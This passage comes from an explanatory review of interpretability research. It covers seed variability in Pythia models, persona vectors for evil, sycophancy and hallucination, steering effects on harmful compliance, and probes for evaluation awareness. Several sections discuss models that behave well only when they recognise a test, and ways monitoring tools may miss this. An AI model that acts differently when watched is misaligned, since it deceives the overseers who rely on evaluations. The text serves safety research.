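The researchers then repeated the attention measurements in nine other seeds of the smallest model. Attention and performance again rose early, mostly between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. But the head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Someone who relied on the original result to disable the layer-3 heads in another seed would therefore have about an even chance of choosing the wrong layer. The ablations covered only the main release, so we can't be sure that the layer-4 heads have the same function.

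This finding does not independently confirm Trott's result on position. Both studies used the same nine models, and the informative word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so the studies may have measured the same heads.

### Changing heads within one training run

The attention head that performs a task can also change within a single training run. Rivière and Trott found that one of the two heads they studied mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later, which they call "passing the baton". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied such changes in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

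Researchers looked for *circuits* at each of 154 checkpoints. A circuit is the smallest set of components and connections that can do a task by itself. They chose the connections with a form of attribution patching. To test a circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with activations from a misleading input, and required the model to keep at least 80% of its performance. The four tasks included naming the person who received a drink and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

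The relevant types of attention head appeared at similar points in training in models of every size, though larger models used larger circuits. For example, the heads that move a name into the answer formed after two to eight billion tokens. Individual heads later lost their roles and others took over, but the model still found the name by much the same steps.

One of their results shows why matching components by function may not be enough. Some heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2, these heads make the name task harder because they suppress the right name, but in Pythia they help because they suppress the wrong one. Classifying heads by function would put both in the same category, although ablating them should have opposite effects on the task.

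Tigges and colleagues conclude that studying circuits in small models can help us understand larger ones. Their evidence supports this for simple tasks that even small models can learn, but they checked the algorithm in detail mainly for the name task. They also had only one training run per model size, so they could not separate the effects of size from those of the seed.

### Copies that grow apart as they improve

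Similar internal parts do not guarantee similar predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. They measured the difference between two copies' predictions with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

KL = Σ p(s) × ln [p(s) / q(s)], summing over every possible next token s

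where p and q are the probabilities that the two copies give. It is zero only if the copies agree exactly. If one copy gives two candidate words 80% and 20%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.09. Both copies prefer the same word, so a test that recorded only their answers would have found no difference.

Training had four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every copy gives all tokens nearly equal probability, so the copies are similar.
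2. From step 16 to 256 they become more similar, because they all learn how common each word is.
3. From step 256 to 2,000 they grow apart as they begin to use context.
4. After step 2,000 the larger models slowly become more similar again. The smallest stay about as different as they were at the start.

Each copy got better at predicting text throughout training, but the copies improved in different ways. Their predictions differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare words, the predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start.

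The third phase overlaps with the period when previous-token heads form, so the copies were developing the same kind of head while their predictions diverged. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads might then stabilise the models, because the fourth phase begins at about the time these heads appear. This timing is the only evidence, and the initial increase in the learning rate ends at about the same step.

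Agreement between seeds can also be misleading early in training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that it peaked at about 0.7 on multiple-choice questions near step 1,000, then fell to 0.5 by the end. They suspect the models agreed at first because they all chose the same wrong answers by default.

### How many copies researchers can get

Most of these studies depend on a few public collections of retrained models. The largest is PolyPythias, a set of retrained Pythia models. Including the original runs, it has ten seeds at each of five sizes. Each run has 154 checkpoints, and about 7,000 checkpoints across the collection are new. The release also includes the training text in the order each seed used. Van der Wal and colleagues compare PolyPythias with three earlier collections.

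| Collection | Model size | Training runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | One size of BERT | 25 | Final models, plus 28 earlier checkpoints for five runs |
| GPT-2 copies from Stanford | 124 and 355 million weights | 5 of each | 600 per run |
| Llama 2 copies | 7 billion weights | 10 | 21 analysed, none released |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million weights | 10 of each size | 154 per run |

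The seed in the new PolyPythias runs changes both the starting weights and the batches of text, so comparing two of these runs is not enough to tell whether the weights or the batches caused a difference.

Even ten copies are few. If a component appears in every one of n copies, the highest share of retrained models that could lack it, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a neuron appears in every copy examined, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the share of copies that lack it is 45% for five copies, 26% for ten and 6% for fifty. So a neuron that appears in all five copies of GPT-2 may be absent from a large minority of other copies.

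A few unusual runs can also dominate the results from a small collection. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of each run's weights to predict its final accuracy. For models with 410 million weights, the prediction explained 99% of the variance, but two of the ten runs were unstable, and the method mostly distinguished these two from the rest. It also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it would have given little early warning.

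Developers usually release a large model from only one training run. Ten runs take ten times the compute, and a developer gains little commercially from releasing nine more models that perform about as well as the first. Trott points out that public models are not a representative sample of the models that could exist, because developers choose them for their own research or commercial purposes. Trott compares this with cognitive science, which long drew conclusions about people in general from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. A component may appear in every public model because language models tend to develop it, or because developers use similar data and training methods. Distinguishing between these explanations would require models that nobody has a commercial reason to train.

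## Character traits and test awareness across many language models

Few developers retrain a large model from scratch, but researchers can create a population of models at lower cost by fine-tuning one released model on many datasets. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues used this approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025) to study undesirable character traits in chat models. They combined correlational and causal methods by measuring the same internal direction in every fine-tuned copy and also steering along it.

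In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) began with a survey of whether larger models are better at distinguishing a test from ordinary use. This matters for safety because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass the test and still be dangerous.

### A trait as a direction

A *persona vector* is the difference between a model's average activations when it displays a trait and when it does not. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues describe how to compute one in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

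1. Write one prompt that asks for the trait, such as evil, and another that asks for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both prompts.
3. Have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that are incoherent or don't show what the prompt asked for.
4. Average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers of each kind, and subtract:

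v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Suppose the layer has only two activations, which average (4, 3) in evil answers and (1, −1) in harmless ones. Then v is (3, 4), which has length 5.

The vector can serve as an internal measure or as an intervention. To measure a new answer, the researcher projects its average activation a onto the vector:

score = (a · v) / |v|

An answer with an average activation of (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations h while the model is writing:

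h ← h + c × μ × v / |v|

where μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer and c sets the strength. With μ = 20 and c = 0.1, this adds (1.2, 1.6) and raises the score from 2 to 4. The score at that layer rises by definition, so the real test is whether the model's answers change. They usually do, up to a point. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait scores rise steadily with the strength of steering, but *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that answers become less coherent at extreme strengths.

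### Tracking what fine-tuning changes

*Persona Vectors* studied three traits, evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), in fine-tuned copies of two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It measured how far fine-tuning had moved each copy's average activation along a trait's vector, and compared this with the change in the copy's behaviour. Copies that moved further along the vector generally expressed the trait more. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that adding a trait's vector induced the trait and subtracting it suppressed the trait, so the vectors could also control these changes.

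The finding may explain why narrow training sometimes has broad effects. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can become hostile in unrelated conversations. According to *Where is the Mind?*, this happens because moving along an existing "evil" direction reduces the training loss more efficiently than learning the narrow habit does.

Developers can also use the vectors to screen training data. If the answers in a dataset lie far along the evil direction, training on them will probably shift the model in that direction, so developers can remove them beforehand.

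The fine-tuning data confounds this correlation, since it influences both the activations and the behaviour. Steering avoids that problem, but it shows only that the vector can produce the trait. Fine-tuning might produce the same trait through a different mechanism.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers fine-tuned models on reactions that imply certain beliefs, subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's, and added the difference to the original model. This difference was only part of what fine-tuning had changed in the activations, but adding it was enough to change the model's answers to a questionnaire about the beliefs. Across several layers and strengths, the largest shifts were 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families,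 respectively. Typical settings produced smaller shifts.

### What two base models can support

The fine-tuned models in *Persona Vectors* are all copies of two base models, so they provide only two independent tests of whether the relation holds for a new base model. They are better evidence about new fine-tuned copies of the same two models, which is the kind of evidence a developer needs when monitoring its own training.

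Moskvoretskii and colleagues later extracted working vectors from two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, whose developers have released checkpoints from pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). In OLMo-3, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. The relation between score and behaviour may vary by trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that persona scores rose with the strength of the trait requested in a prompt, but the relation was notably weak for hallucination.

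Fine-tuning a model for one trait also changes largely unrelated behavior. In 240 runs, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to induce 24 traits in three models using prompts, examples and two kinds of training. The average effect on other traits was about a quarter of the effect on the intended one. Fine-tuning for cooperation, for instance, made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

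They also observed *drift*, a set of changes that appeared whichever trait they targeted. Drift may confound results from persona vectors. If a vector points partly in the direction of drift, longer fine-tuning will move a model further along it, and longer fine-tuning on harmful data will also make the model behave worse. Comparing copies with equal amounts of training on different data would help separate drift from changes in the trait.

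Hunter and colleagues best predicted the side effects of fine-tuning a model on demonstrations by using the side effects of the same fine-tuning on the other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5 saw only descriptions of the experiment and the traits, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.35. The 0.71 somewhat overstates how well the first method works, because two of the three models were Qwen3.5-9B and its base version.

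### Different vectors can have the same effect

Successful steering does not show that a vector is the model's own representation of the trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a vector made for sycophancy with vectors made for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the sycophancy vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although they pointed in quite different directions from it. Similarly, the earliest vectors from OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones but could still steer the finished model.

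A trait such as sycophancy may not be a single thing. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that datasets about sycophancy fell into two clusters in two Llama models. Probes worked well within a cluster but poorly across clusters. A single sycophancy score could therefore miss one of the two forms.

### Steering during training also changes refusals

Developers can also steer a model during training. In *preventative steering*, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

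Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserved the model's score on a general knowledge test. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also left safety unchanged. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination, with different amounts of steering, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

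| Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination, which had scored above 96% in all three models without steering. Knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any set of runs, so a developer who checked only knowledge and the target trait would have missed the change in refusals, which in this case was an improvement. For sycophancy, the effects on harmful compliance were smaller, and their direction differed between safety tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance on HarmBench ended where it had started, while on another test it rose from 42% to 59%.

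Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering mostly counteracted this damage. Each result comes from a single run. None of the three conditions they compared steered with a random vector of the same length, so some of the effect may come from disturbing training in general rather than from this particular vector.

### Does test awareness grow with size?

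Chaudhary and colleagues worked with open models of 0.27 to 70 billion weights. For each model, they computed a direction from 203 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation. As with persona vectors, the direction at each layer was a difference of average activations. They then used it as a probe on 400 other prompts, some typical of tests and some of ordinary use, and calculated the AUROC. Each model's final score was

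awareness = largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers

They report that this score rises with model size according to a power law, and that developers could use the law to forecast the behaviour of larger models. The study took about 30 hours of GPU time because it required no training or interventions.

Chaudhary and colleagues put the number of models at 15, but name only ten outside the Qwen family: five from Gemma 3, two from Phi-3, two from Llama 3.1 and one from GPT-OSS. They left Qwen out of the main analysis because they suspected that its models had seen test data during training, and they report in an appendix that Qwen's scores did not grow with size. Excluding a family that contradicts the trend makes the trend look more regular than it is, even if their suspicion is correct.

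Family and size are also partly confounded. The two smallest models are both from Gemma and the largest is from Llama, so a difference between these families could look like an effect of size. Only Gemma has more than two sizes, and two sizes can show a rise or a fall but not a power law. The paper plots a smoothed trend line without reporting an exponent or a measure of fit. The score also cannot exceed 0.5, so it could not follow a rising power law indefinitely.

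### What the probe's accuracy measures

A probe shows only that information is present. Here, that information may not be about being tested, because test prompts and real requests also differ in topic, style and length. Larger models might simply be better at distinguishing kinds of text. Probing the same models for an unrelated distinction would show whether the effect of model size is specific to tests.

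Taking the absolute value also gives an AUROC of 0.3 the same awareness score as an AUROC of 0.7. But an AUROC of 0.3 means that the probe usually ranks test prompts as *less* test-like than ordinary ones, so the direction has failed to generalise from the questions used to compute it. Choosing the best layer favours deeper models, as it did in comparisons of representations, though chance alone would add little here. With 200 prompts of each kind and a useless probe, the expected maximum score is about 0.06 for 20 independent layers and 0.08 for 80.

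*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied much the same method to 11 models, with more sizes per family. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | Billions of weights | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
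| | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The probe's AUROC does not rise steadily with model size in any family. In Gemma 2 the probe gets worse with size, and in Qwen 2.5 the rank correlation between size and AUROC is about −0.09. These results count against a general law of improvement with size, although the replication is not exact, because most of the models differ from those in the original analysis and none has more than 32 billion weights. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

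The probes did not predict the models' own answers either. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between the last two columns is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. (The smallest Llama model gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.)

One of Manek's results suggests that a high AUROC may not require test awareness. In the Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the best probe was at a relative depth of 0.021, which corresponds to the first of its 48 layers. Manek recorded activations at the input to each layer, and the first layer's input at each position depends only on the token there, because no attention head has yet combined information from different tokens. This is hard to reconcile with Manek's suggestion that larger models may recognise the context earlier. The probe came from activations at answer tokens such as "A" and "B", so at this layer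 it could reflect only the difference between those tokens. It still scored 0.754, presumably because the two sets of prompts use different words.

### Steering test awareness in four models

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) combined probes with steering. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as a statement that the model is talking to a real user paired with a statement that it is talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models they tested, which had 7 to 49 billion weights, the direction at the best layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

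The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model rated their answers from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (a change of strategy because of it), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly with the answer's rating (at most 0.19), and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

Steering nevertheless had an effect when Heidari and colleagues tried it in four models. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. At full strength, the added vector was about as long as the model's average activation, so this was a large disturbance.

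Steering with the direction can therefore make some models talk about being tested, but the direction's natural level barely predicts when they do so. The steering effect is weak evidence about how the models normally behave, because a vector computed from prompts that mention an evaluator may simply make evaluators a more likely topic. The experiment's 3,374 steering runs also do not test the claim about size, since they cover only two sizes from each of two families.

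### Why the baseline has to see the transcript

Suppose a tool that reads activations predicts a model's behaviour better than chance. It may still be useless to someone who can read what the model wrote, because the same information may be in the text. The relevant quantity is the *uplift*:

uplift = accuracy with transcript and tool − accuracy with transcript alone

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. To get questions with known answers, they first had an automated investigator search a model's responses for odd behaviour, edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and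 "b".

A second model, the predictor, then received the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it had shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15 points. Some predictors could also query one of three tools that read the first model's activations. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes them in words, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks them into a small number of labelled features.

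The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| What the predictor saw | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

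The tools could have looked successful if they had not been compared with the transcript alone. On a subset of the claims, Karvonen and colleagues counted clues in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions that supported the proposed cause. The clues alone predicted the outcome better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. The transcript alone gave 0.77, and adding the clues changed that by only 0.001.

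They applied a similar check to four published cases in which researchers had used such a tool to find out why a model behaved oddly. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for likely causes. In each case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. So a tool can produce a correct explanation that a reader could have guessed without it.

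Persona vectors need an equivalent comparison. For screening training data, the baseline is a language model that reads and judges the same data. For monitoring fine-tuning, the baseline is a set of ordinary questions put to the fine-tuned model.

### Where reading activations might still help

The same kinds of tools helped in earlier studies where researchers fine-tuned a model to hide a secret or a quirk. Karvonen and colleagues think such narrow training leaves unusual content in the activations that is absent from the prompt, so tools can find it easily. When behaviour arises naturally, the cause is usually in the prompt, and the tools fail to reveal its link to the behaviour. The fine-tuned copies in *Persona Vectors* may be relatively easy cases for the same reason.

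The negative result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene would nearly be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also studied fairly simple behaviours whose causes can be checked by editing a prompt.

In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the study, project supervisor Samuel Marks argues that the tools are most likely to help where such edits are impractical. His main example is a model that avoids causing harm because it has recognised a test but does not say so. Making the test more realistic would check this directly, but it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone.

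This is a reasonable defence, and the results from Heidari and colleagues show that a transcript can lack any mention of tests. But these cases have no known answers, so it is hard to tell whether a tool's reading is right. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. For test awareness, this could mean steering a model towards the ordinary-use side of the direction and checking whether it behaves worse.
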